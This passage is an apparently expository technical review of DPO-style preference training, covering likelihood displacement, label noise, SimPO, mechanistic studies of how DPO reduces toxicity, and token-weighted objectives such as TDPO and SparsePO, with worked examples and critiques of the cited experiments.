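The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical. The fit isn't perfect, because the measured inner products in the second and third rows were too small to predict a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their approximation is too loose in this setting. They also found the effect with human labels: when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on Stiennon's summary comparisons, the chosen and rejected summaries tended to become less likely together. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports such falls on test data too.

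### No, never and yes

Razin and colleagues found severe displacement even in pairs with one-word responses, which should be safe according to Yuan and colleagues' analysis. They gave models statements to agree or disagree with in a single token, chose the preferred and rejected answers themselves, and trained on one statement at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten statements.

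| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

In the third row, much of the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". But when the two answers meant nearly the same thing, the probability often went to an answer with the opposite meaning. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

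A language model computes a vector from the text so far and scores each possible next word by the inner product of that vector with the word's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose, for illustration, that word vectors have two coordinates, agreement and emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is then (0.2, −1). Adding this to the text's vector changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, of "No" by −0.2 and of "Yes" by +0.2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, so the loss falls, but "Yes" gains the most because the subtraction removes the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share.

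Yuan and colleagues' result doesn't account for this, because their proof holds the text's vector fixed and assumes that the model's probability is initially spread across several words.

An experiment on refusals shows the same problem in longer responses. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most of a set of unsafe prompts and sampled two responses to each prompt. A judge model marked refusals as better than answers, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so small differences in wording or content decided the label. After DPO training on these labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though no label had favoured an answer over a refusal.

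These were proxy labels, but the loss would treat human labels the same way. If annotators choose the politer of two refusals because of one word, DPO may make the model less likely to refuse in general. Pairs that differ in a single word may be among the worst for training on the answer, even though they are ideal for testing whether annotators react to that word.

### Which pairs cause displacement

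The number of words by which two responses differ turns out to be a poor guide. Razin and colleagues propose a measure based on the model's internal vectors, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

$S_w$ is the sum of the vectors that the model computes just before each token of the chosen response, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. Two identical responses score 0. Two clearly different responses usually score well below 0, but a long rejected response can make the score positive.

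The researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher CHES and rose in the lowest groups. When the researchers ranked the pairs by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, the probability of the chosen responses rose in almost every group. This result doesn't rule out a fall for near-identical pairs, because few pairs in UltraFeedback are likely to be as similar as the two cake replies.

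In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response also prevented the drop, but filtering the pairs increased refusals more.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect and looked for ways to limit it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute the effect to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses but measure that similarity differently, and that DPO tends to harm performance on mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so probability that leaves the chosen response will often go to a wrong one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with another measure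 and reports less displacement. It proves that a condition on the new measure is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that the condition is sufficient.

A training curve can fall without displacement in Razin's sense. In *ACPO* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, the implicit reward of the chosen responses under DPO rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the reward of the rejected responses fell to −25. A reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so the decline reversed only part of the earlier gains. Almost all of the margin of 27 came from making the rejected responses less likely.

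### What one wrong label does

A wrong label reverses every sign in the gradient. If an annotator mistakenly marks the "fool" reply as chosen, DPO raises the probability of the insult and lowers the probability of "cook" and the words after it. If an accurate 200-word answer is wrongly marked as rejected, DPO lowers the probability of all 200 words. In the Anthropic pair about a senator's home address, the rejected response was a polite refusal, so DPO lowers the probability of each word in it.

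Wrong labels also gain weight during training. Once the model has learned to prefer "cook" with a margin of 2, another correct label on the pair has a coefficient of 0.1 × σ(−2), or 0.012. A wrong one has 0.1 × σ(2), or 0.088, more than seven times as much. Rafailov and colleagues included this weighting to concentrate training on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and they found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. But the weight is just as large when the model is right and the label is wrong.

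If a share ε of the labels on a pair is wrong, the average coefficient is

$$\beta\big((1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-M) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(M)\big) = \beta\big(\sigma(-M) - \varepsilon\big)$$

With 30% wrong labels, it starts at 0.02 instead of 0.05 and reaches zero at a margin of 0.85. Training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly, and stops earlier.

This calculation assumes many labels for the same pair. Preference datasets usually have one, and a large model can fit a wrong label by memorising it. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) split 128 Anthropic pairs into halves by how clearly a small model favoured the chosen response before training, then trained the model on them. A reward model's preferences matched 82.8% of the labels in the clearer half and 59.4% in the other. Under DPO, the loss fell almost equally fast in both halves, so the model fitted the doubtful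 labels about as readily as the more reliable ones.

They also flipped Anthropic labels at random, trained models with DPO and had a safety classifier judge their responses.

| Labels flipped | Responses judged safe | Win rate, judged by a GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 59.3% |
| 30% | 42% | 56.8% |
| 40% | 38% | 53.4% |

The decline is fairly gentle, considering that when 40% of the labels are flipped, they nearly cancel the rest. These flips were added to whatever errors the labels already contained, so the table doesn't show how a model would do with perfect labels.

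Random flips are also a mild test here, because their effects on any one word tend to average out. If many annotators reject good answers that contain the same swearword, their labels all push that word in the same direction. The other words in those answers recover only if they appear often enough in chosen responses elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues also tested flips that were more likely when two responses were close in quality, but these don't concentrate errors on particular words either. At the 40% noise level, 38% of DPO's responses were again safe.

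### Averaging over length

SimPO, a 2024 method by Meng, Xia and Chen, divides each response's log probability by its length and drops the reference model. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the resulting averages for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss that Yuan and colleagues give is equal to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad a = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a gap that the chosen response has to exceed. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, express the difference as token weights: DPO gives every token a weight of 1, and SimPO gives every token a weight of 1/|y|.

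Both cake replies have eight words, so if β is 0.8 for SimPO, each token's factor is 0.8/8 = 0.1, the same as in DPO with β = 0.1. SimPO has no reference model, so the sigmoid's argument doesn't necessarily start at zero, but it does here if γ is 0.3 and the "cook" reply starts out about 20 times as likely as the "fool" reply. Every coefficient is then the same as in the first table, and "fool" still has one share in four.

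Averaging changes how much the insult counts in replies of different lengths. In the table, the sigmoid factor is held at 0.5 and both replies in a pair are equally long.

| | DPO, β = 0.1 | SimPO, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on the insult in an 8-word reply | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Coefficient on the insult in a 55-word reply | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| The insult's share of the push in the 55-word reply | 1 in 51 | 1 in 51 |

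SimPO doesn't help training distinguish an insult from the 50 words after it, and it gives an insult a weaker training signal in a long reply than in a short one.

SimPO's division by reply length also prevents the updates to a shared opening from cancelling. Suppose both replies begin "That happens when a", and the chosen reply has 8 words while the rejected one has 55. Each of these four words gets a weight of +0.05 from the chosen reply and −0.007 from the rejected one, so SimPO makes them more likely only because the chosen reply is shorter. With DPO, the two weights cancel whatever the lengths of the replies.

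Averaging is meant to stop models from learning to write at length. The chosen response is often longer, and DPO then gives it a larger total weight. Li and colleagues argue that this lets a model increase the margin by adding length instead of quality. SimPO gives both responses a total weight of 1.

Averaging doesn't prevent displacement. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with summaries, the average log probability per token fell for both chosen and rejected responses under SimPO. By their analysis, SimPO makes displacement less likely than DPO does mainly when the two responses differ greatly in length, and those in the cake pair do not. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines a length-averaged version of DPO with an extra term that supports the chosen response's probability, and reports that the fall largely disappears. It attributes this to the extra term but reports no test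 of the loss without that term.

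## What training against toxic text changes inside a model

DPO makes the toxic terms in rejected responses less probable, but many changes to a model's parameters could have that effect. The model might lose the ability to produce insults and swearwords, or it might keep that ability and use it less often. Experiments on small models suggest that the ability remains, though researchers disagree about how DPO reduces its use.

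### Neurons that promote toxic terms

Before it scores the possible next words, a language model builds up its vector for the text so far layer by layer. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of several thousand neurons. Neuron i has a fixed value vector $v_i$ and an activation $m_i$, a number that depends on the text. The block adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

to the text's vector. If $v_i$ has a large positive inner product with the vector for "idiot", a positive activation raises the score of "idiot" and a negative one lowers it. Researchers can therefore see which words a neuron promotes by ranking the whole vocabulary by inner product.

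Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for neurons that promote toxic terms in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers). They first trained a probe, here a single direction in the space of the text's vectors, on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, and the words closest to its direction were mostly obscenities. They then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. One of these neurons promotes obscenities along with "garbage" and "trash", and another promotes "idiots", "stupid" and "smug".

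### Bypassed, not removed

To make preference pairs, Lee and colleagues had GPT-2 continue sentences from Wikipedia, twice each. For the chosen continuation, the model picked the most probable token at every step. For the rejected one, they used PPLM, which shifts the model's activations during generation towards text that a classifier is trained to detect, with their toxicity probe as the classifier. This produced 24,576 pairs, although training converged after about 6,000.

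These are proxy labels. The method used to generate each continuation determined its label, so nobody compared the two. Because the methods differ within every pair, DPO may have taught the model to avoid other distinctive features of PPLM's text as well as its toxicity.

Lee and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text. Its average toxicity score from the Perspective API fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its parameters hardly changed. Their cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99 throughout, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The toxic neurons still had the same value vectors, but their activations were lower.

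Lee and colleagues explain this as a bypass of the toxic neurons. Tiny changes across the earlier layers together move the text's vector out of the region where those neurons activate. The researchers also found that a small change to the trained model's weights could restore its original level of toxicity.

The model's next-word predictions are consistent with this account. Before training, the most probable word after "You are such a piece of" was "shit". After training, "work" ranked first and "art" second, and "shit" had dropped only to third. In all three examples that Lee and colleagues print, the swearword is still among the five most probable words after training.

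### How much the toxic neurons explain

If DPO works mainly by suppressing toxic neurons, then suppressing them without training should reduce toxicity about as much. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), using GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They trained each model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of the kind described above. For each model, they also fitted a separate toxicity probe and selected the 256 neurons most closely aligned with it.

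Their test uses activation patching. They took the model as it was before DPO and set the activations of the selected neurons to the average values that the same neurons have after DPO. Then they let the model write and measured the toxicity score T with Detoxify, another classifier. The share of DPO's effect that the selected neurons explain is

$$\frac{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

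For GPT-2 Medium, patching lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. The share is therefore 0.080/0.335, or 24%.

| Model | Score before DPO | Score after DPO | Score with 256 neurons patched | Share explained by the 256 | Share explained by neurons closest to toxic terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 19.7% (59 neurons) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.6% (14 neurons) |
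| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 2.0% (7 neurons) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.4% (3 neurons) |

The last column uses a stricter definition, counting only neurons for which GPT-4o judged at least one of the ten most promoted tokens to be toxic. These neurons are the closest thing to a store of toxic vocabulary in the model, but they explain at most 2% of the effect in the three larger models.

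Toxic neurons still explain far more of the drop than their number would suggest. The 256 neurons are about 0.26% of all MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium and explain roughly 90 times their proportionate share. In Llama, they are about 0.06% and explain roughly 56 times their share. But there are too few of them to account for most of the drop.

The share also depends on the method, though every estimate is below a third. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* switched off the most toxic neurons and attributed 31.8% of the reduction to them. We would expect this method to give a higher figure, because DPO only partly dampens the neurons. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* added up the neurons' direct contributions to the probe's direction and got 4.9%, which leaves out any effect they have on later layers.

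These results are consistent with the finding that DPO leaves the toxic value vectors in place. Yang and colleagues also measured cosine similarities of 0.99 between the vectors before and after training, but they dispute the claim that the bypass works mainly by keeping the toxic neurons' activations low.

### Small shifts in many neurons

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by its alignment with the probe. Each can be positive or negative, so there are four ways to reduce the contribution. The contributions in the table are invented and assume an alignment of 1 or −1. The last two columns show how the neurons whose contribution fell were split among these four groups.

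| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Change in contribution | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.10 → −0.15 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | 0.50 → 0.55 | −0.50 → −0.55 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | −0.10 → −0.05 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

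Patching all four groups together produced 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the groups produce DPO's effect.

The test is weaker than it looks, because Yang and colleagues selected these neurons for having moved in the less toxic direction. Only 52% to 58% of neurons did. The others moved the opposite way, and patching them alone made all four models more toxic (GPT-2 Medium's score rose from 0.545 to 0.853). If DPO had shifted every activation at random, about half the neurons would still have moved in the less toxic direction, and patching only those would probably have lowered toxicity too. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues report almost no correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe (0.001 to 0.004), and they call the shifts largely random. They didn't patch both groups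 together, which would show how much of DPO's effect passes through the MLP blocks.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no information from the trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons ranked highest for alignment, then lowered each neuron's activation by 1% if its value vector pointed towards toxicity and raised it by 1% if the vector pointed away. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama, and more than DPO did in the other three models. The edit had a drawback, though, because the outputs overlapped less with real Wikipedia text. The experiment is good evidence that tiny, coordinated shifts are enough to reduce toxicity, but it doesn't show that DPO coordinates them in this way.

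The researchers then replaced the probe with a direction made from ten words. They averaged the word vectors of five swearwords and insults, and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". In Gemma and Mistral, editing 60% of the neurons along this direction gave lower toxicity scores than DPO training on thousands of pairs, and in GPT-2 Medium and Llama it gave slightly higher ones.

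This suggests that much of the measured improvement is a change in vocabulary. The improvement doesn't show that the models' output became less hostile, because a classifier that reacts to swearwords gives a lower toxicity score to any text without them, including a polite threat.

Toxicity may not be a single direction either. Yang and colleagues split the toxic neurons of GPT-2 Medium into three independent directions, which corresponded to obscenities, milder insults such as "stupid", and sexual terms. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons had moved towards at least one of these directions and away from another. If the three movements were independent coin tosses, 75% of neurons would show such a mixture, so the figure is another sign that most individual shifts are noise. Yang and colleagues instead present it as a complication for their four groups.

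### Whether the ability can be removed

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" after DPO, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could expose them. They infer this from how thinly DPO's changes are spread.

More recent attempts to remove toxicity have also found it spread widely through the model. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) suppressed selected layers without retraining. Moderate edits lowered one measure of toxicity in a small Llama-type model from 44.6% to 29.8% with little loss of fluency, but the strongest edits made every model incoherent. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that an existing unlearning method worked poorly when adapted to toxicity, and instead uses an objective that covers several layers. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference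 Optimization* (2026) builds erasure into preference training, and notes that the effect of such training depends heavily on whose preferences it uses.

It is uncertain how far the DPO results apply to models trained on human choices. The models had 355 million to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chat models, and had no earlier training as assistants. Every pair was also built to differ in toxicity, whereas few of Anthropic's pairs differ in their use of listed offensive or harmful words. Human labels would therefore give a model a much weaker and noisier signal about toxic terms, and its neurons might change differently.

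### Style features and safety features

Pairs built around toxicity also can't show what a model learns from ordinary preference data, where responses differ in many ways at once. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, using UltraFeedback responses labeled by a reward model.

Ferrao and colleagues froze two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, and trained a small adapter with the SimPO loss to turn features up or down in one layer. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's vector as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Each feature has an automatically generated description, such as "Dashes and em-dashes in text". They used these features rather than individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

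Another language model, DeepSeek V3, sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features concern punctuation, formatting and structure, while alignment features concern topics such as ethics, safety and honesty. DeepSeek V3's decisions agreed moderately to well with a human annotator's. The adapter raised the proportion of style features among active features by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and reduced the proportion of alignment features by 44% and 54%, respectively.

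To see which changes lowered the training loss, Ferrao and colleagues cancelled the adapter's changes to one category at a time.

| Model | Loss before training | With the full adapter | Without changes to alignment features | Without changes to style features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

In the smaller model, cancelling the style changes raised the loss 37 times as much per feature as cancelling the alignment changes. In the larger model, the ratio was 5.5 (an appendix gives 4.8). The ratios are still about 22 and 3 under the least favourable assumptions about sorting errors. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards presentation as a stand-in for quality.

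Their follow-up experiment weakens this conclusion for the larger model. When they trained a new adapter that couldn't change style features, the larger model's loss was 2.62, almost as low as when the adapter could change them. The larger model uses style features when they are available but largely doesn't need them. The smaller model's loss fell only to 3.90 under the same restriction.

The adapters also badly damaged the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and the smaller model's printed samples include answers with no spaces between words. Blocking the adapter from using style features raised the larger model's win rate to only 5.6%. A model that still writes coherently after ordinary preference training may depend on different features.

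The comparison also provides little evidence about polarity words. The instructions to DeepSeek excluded emotions from the style category and included flattery in the alignment category, so a learned preference for "great question" would probably count as alignment. The bias towards formatting may also come from the reward model that labelled the pairs.

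## Objectives that weight words differently

DPO's loss gives "fool" the same coefficient as each harmless word after it, so the word that decided the label gets only a small part of the total weight. Several later methods weight tokens unequally. One of them, SparsePO, whose developers justify it with the claim about toxic terms, builds on an earlier loss, Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO).

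### A KL term for each token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed TDPO in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* to address uneven drift from the reference model. When they trained a model on film reviews with DPO, its predictions moved away from the reference model's much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. DPO limits this divergence only over whole responses, so it doesn't control where the drift happens.

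Their derivation uses the advantage of a token. This is the expected reward after that token, Q, minus the average of Q over all the tokens that the reference model might have chosen in its place. Balancing reward against KL divergence at a single position gives

$$Q_t = \beta q_t + \beta \log Z_t$$

where $q_t$ is the implicit token reward and $Z_t$ depends only on the text so far. Subtracting the average removes $Z_t$ and leaves

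$$A_t = \beta q_t + \beta D_t, \qquad D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

$D_t$ compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at position t. It appears because the average of $q_t$ under the reference model equals $-D_t$.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model can compare two responses by their summed advantages. If M is DPO's margin, and $K_w$ and $K_l$ are the sums of $D_t$ over the chosen and rejected responses, the new margin is

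$$M + \beta\,(K_w - K_l)$$

A side effect of this loss is that the model can also widen the margin by drifting further from the reference model on chosen responses. A second version of TDPO therefore treats $K_w$ as a constant when calculating the gradient. It also multiplies the added term by a number α, which Zeng and colleagues set to 0.5 in most experiments.

The divergence at a position depends on the words before it, not on the word at that position. In the cake pair, the first five positions have the same divergence in both replies, even though the fifth word is "cook" in one and "fool" in the other. These terms cancel in the first version of TDPO. In the second, only the rejected reply's terms have a gradient, so they slow any change at the fifth position, including the change from "fool" to "cook". Both versions still give every $q_t$ a weight of 1, so TDPO controls drift token by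 token without favouring the word that decided the label.

Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues. They used the entropy of 25 samples to measure how varied its answers were.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| DPO with the KL divergence reversed | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO, second version | 67.3% | 4.92 |

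The paper describes accuracy only as the accuracy of generated responses relative to the chosen ones in the test data, so it is unclear what counted as correct. The gain in variety is easier to interpret. It follows from the design, because the reversed KL divergence heavily penalises a model for dropping words that the reference model would have used.

### Masks on the reward and on the divergence

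Christopoulou and colleagues add a weight $m_t$, which they call a mask, to the KL penalty at each position. The model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}(A_t) - \beta\, m_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

and the exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y_t) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)\, e^{\,Q_t/(\beta m_t)}$$

A mask of 1 gives TDPO's objective, and a smaller one lets the model move further from the reference at that position. Rearranging for Q gives $\beta m_t q_t + \beta m_t \log Z_t$, so the mask now multiplies the implicit token reward as well. The resulting loss is $-\log\sigma(U - \delta)$, with

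$$U = \beta\Big(\sum_t m_t^{\,w} q_t^{\,w} - \sum_t m_t^{\,l} q_t^{\,l}\Big)$$

$$\delta = \beta\Big(\sum_t n_t^{\,w} \tilde{D}_t^{\,w} - \sum_t n_t^{\,l} \tilde{D}_t^{\,l}\Big)$$

where $n_t$ is the mask on the divergence, and $\tilde{D}_t$ is the divergence with the trained model first and the reference model second. The derivation produces one mask for both terms, so $n_t = m_t$. Christopoulou and colleagues also train a version with two separate masks, which the derivation doesn't cover.

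SparsePO is intended to be equivalent to TDPO when every mask is 1, and the 2024 preprint states that it is, but the preprint's formulas don't agree. With these masks, TDPO adds the chosen response's divergence to the margin and subtracts the rejected response's, while SparsePO's formula does the opposite.

The discrepancy comes from the step where the preprint's derivation replaces the reference model's average of $q_t$ with a divergence, $\tilde{D}_t$. Suppose that "cook" and "fool" are the only possible fifth words, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The average of $q_t$ is then 0.5 log 1.6 + 0.5 log 0.4, or −0.22, while $\tilde{D}_t$ is +0.19. Taken literally, the printed loss encourages drift on rejected responses, which TDPO was meant to limit. If the code follows TDPO's formula, the error affects only the paper.

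### Where the mask values come from

The first type of mask needs no training. It is computed from the frozen reference model's activations, which are averaged at each token, standardised across the response, and then averaged over all layers. The same mask applies to both terms. The derivation requires masks between 0 and 1, but standardised values average to zero over a response, so some must be negative. The method section does not describe a step that brings them into the required range.

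The second type is a small network that trains alongside the language model. For each layer of the reference model it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(H_t \cdot w + b\big)$$

where $H_t$ is that layer's vector for token t, w and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A further learned combination and another ReLU merge the layers into one number. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate networks for chosen and rejected responses, but these overfitted, so one network handles both. The masks play no part once training ends.

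ReLU makes it easy for the network to give many tokens a weight of exactly zero, which is the sparsity in the method's name. But the exact solution divides by $m_t$, so the derivation requires every mask to be above some small positive number and does not cover these zeros.

### Whether a mask may depend on the word it weights

The derivation also assumes that the mask at position t depends only on earlier tokens. The term $\beta m_t \log Z_t$ is then the same for every word that could fill the position, and subtracting the average removes it. If the mask varies with the word itself, a remainder is left:

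$$\beta \log Z_t\,\big(m(y_t) - \bar{m}\big)$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the reference model's average mask over all possible words. The loss leaves this remainder out, and nobody can calculate it without knowing Q.

The learned mask appears to break this condition because its formula uses the reference model's vector for $y_t$, which a model normally computes after processing $y_t$. The code may instead use the vector from the previous position, which predicts $y_t$, and the condition would then hold. The activation-based mask breaks the condition regardless, because standardising across the response uses the average over all tokens, including later ones.

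In the cake pair, "cook" and "fool" both follow "That happens when a", so a mask that meets the condition must give them the same weight. It can learn that an insult is likely to matter at this point in a sentence, but it can't give a word extra weight for being an insult. A mask that depends on the word itself can, but then the term is missing. The claim about toxic words therefore supports the kind of mask that the derivation excludes.

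A loss can work well without an exact derivation, so SparsePO may still be a good training method, but the case for it depends on experiments.

### A mask on the cake pair

Masks change the coefficient of each token's log probability from $\beta\sigma(-M)$ to $\beta m_t \sigma(-M)$. The table uses invented masks for the rejected reply at the start of training, with β = 0.1 and no divergence term.

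| Word | Mask | Coefficient under DPO | Coefficient with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| That, happens, when, a | 0 | −0.05 each | 0 |
| fool | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| opens | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| the | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| oven | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under DPO, the first four words cancel against the same words in the chosen reply, and "fool" gets a quarter of the remaining weight. The mask raises its share to five sevenths, or 71%.

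Longer replies need a much more selective mask. If 50 words follow the insult, the insult receives about 2% of the push under DPO. A mask that removes 80% of those words at random and leaves the other ten at full weight raises this share to only 1 in 11, or 9%. For the insult to receive half the push, the mask values on the 50 words would have to average 0.02.

### What the masks learn

On film reviews, with separate masks, the reward mask at first removes about 80% of tokens. That share rises slightly, then falls steadily to as little as 20% by the end of training. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that the mask first selects the words most informative about sentiment and then adds others.

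The starting level is weak evidence for this because a new mask network has learned nothing from the labels yet, so the 80% may come from its initialisation. The final level also fits poorly with the idea that a few words decide a preference, since in some runs four tokens in five still had a non-zero weight. Many of these weights may have been tiny, which the sparsity figure wouldn't show because it counts only zeros.

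A heat map of one positive review illustrates what the reward mask selects. The separate masks highlighted phrases such as "watch it again", while a single mask for both terms highlighted more tokens and was noisier. "Watch it again" expresses approval without polarity words, so a sentiment lexicon would miss it.

In other tasks, the best levels of sparsity were 0.6 to 0.8 for Anthropic's dialogues and 0.2 to 0.4 for summaries and code. The explanation for code is plausible, because a program needs correct names, indentation and return values throughout, so most of its tokens affect whether it runs. For dialogue, Christopoulou and colleagues don't show which tokens the masks kept, so their conjecture about toxic terms is untested. Toxic terms are unlikely to explain the best setting for the whole dialogue dataset, because few of its pairs differ in their use of listed offensive or harmful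 words.

A control experiment raises further doubts. Christopoulou and colleagues trained Pythia 410M on a mixed preference dataset with random numbers between 0 and 1 in place of the learned mask. They tested the models on Open LLM Leaderboard 2, a set of benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

| Mask | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned, with the best setting for weight decay | 8.14 |
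| Learned, with four other settings | 7.46 to 7.89 |
| Random | 7.51 |
| Learned, but rounded to 0 or 1 | 7.01 |

(Weight decay is a penalty that keeps the mask network's parameters small.) The random mask scored within the range of the learned ones. It also beat the best learned mask on four of the five benchmarks that don't test instruction following, though some of the differences are very small. A random mask can't identify the words that decided a label, so at least part of any benefit must come from something else, such as a smaller or noisier update.

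### Results on dialogue, summaries and code

The 2024 preprint evaluates models trained on Anthropic's dialogues on the same leaderboard. These models are versions of Pythia 1.4B.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Chosen responses only, before preference training | 7.22 |
| DPO | 5.74 |
| TDPO, first version | 5.71 |
| TDPO, second version | 5.32 |
| SimPO | 5.45 |
| Activation-based mask | 6.45 |
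| Learned mask, shared by both terms | 6.65 |
| Learned masks, separate | 6.25 |

Every form of preference training lowered the average score, but the masks made the drop smaller. The activation-based mask did nearly as well as the learned one, even though it doesn't use the labels. These scores don't measure whether the responses became more helpful or less harmful.

The version published in November 2025 adds a more relevant measure, win rate. In its abstract, Christopoulou and colleagues report gains of 10 percentage points for summaries and 3 for the dialogue dataset, for which they had offered the explanation about toxic terms. They also say that the method doesn't compromise the faithfulness of summaries. In the preprint's experiments with a 6-billion-parameter model, the method's summaries were closer to the reference summaries for a given level of variety, but did worse on a measure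 that combines faithfulness with diversity.

The preprint's results on code were mixed, and the abstract no longer lists code among the tasks. Christopoulou and colleagues sampled programs from StarCoder-1B and trained it on 183 problems for which it had produced both passing and failing solutions. The table shows the share of problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 100 attempts. The MBPP test problems come from the same collection as the training problems, while HumanEval is a separate benchmark.

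| Training | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 38.4% | 17.8% | 59.6% |
| DPO | 14.6% | 46.3% | 21.4% | 62.4% |
| Learned mask, shared | 14.2% | 42.7% | 20.9% | 64.8% |
| Learned masks, separate | 14.4% | 44.5% | 19.8% | 62.0% |

DPO does better than the masked model in three of the four columns. The masked model does better only with 100 attempts on MBPP, which may mean that it writes more varied programs.

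### Other sources of weights

A mask network learns the weight of each word from the preference loss. Other methods compute these weights from a comparison of the two responses, from gradients, or from the model's probabilities.

OTPO weights tokens using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one collection into another with the least effort. Here the collections are the tokens of the two responses, and OTPO sets the weights from the resulting matches, without extra labels. On AlpacaEval 2, OTPO raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 10.9% over DPO.

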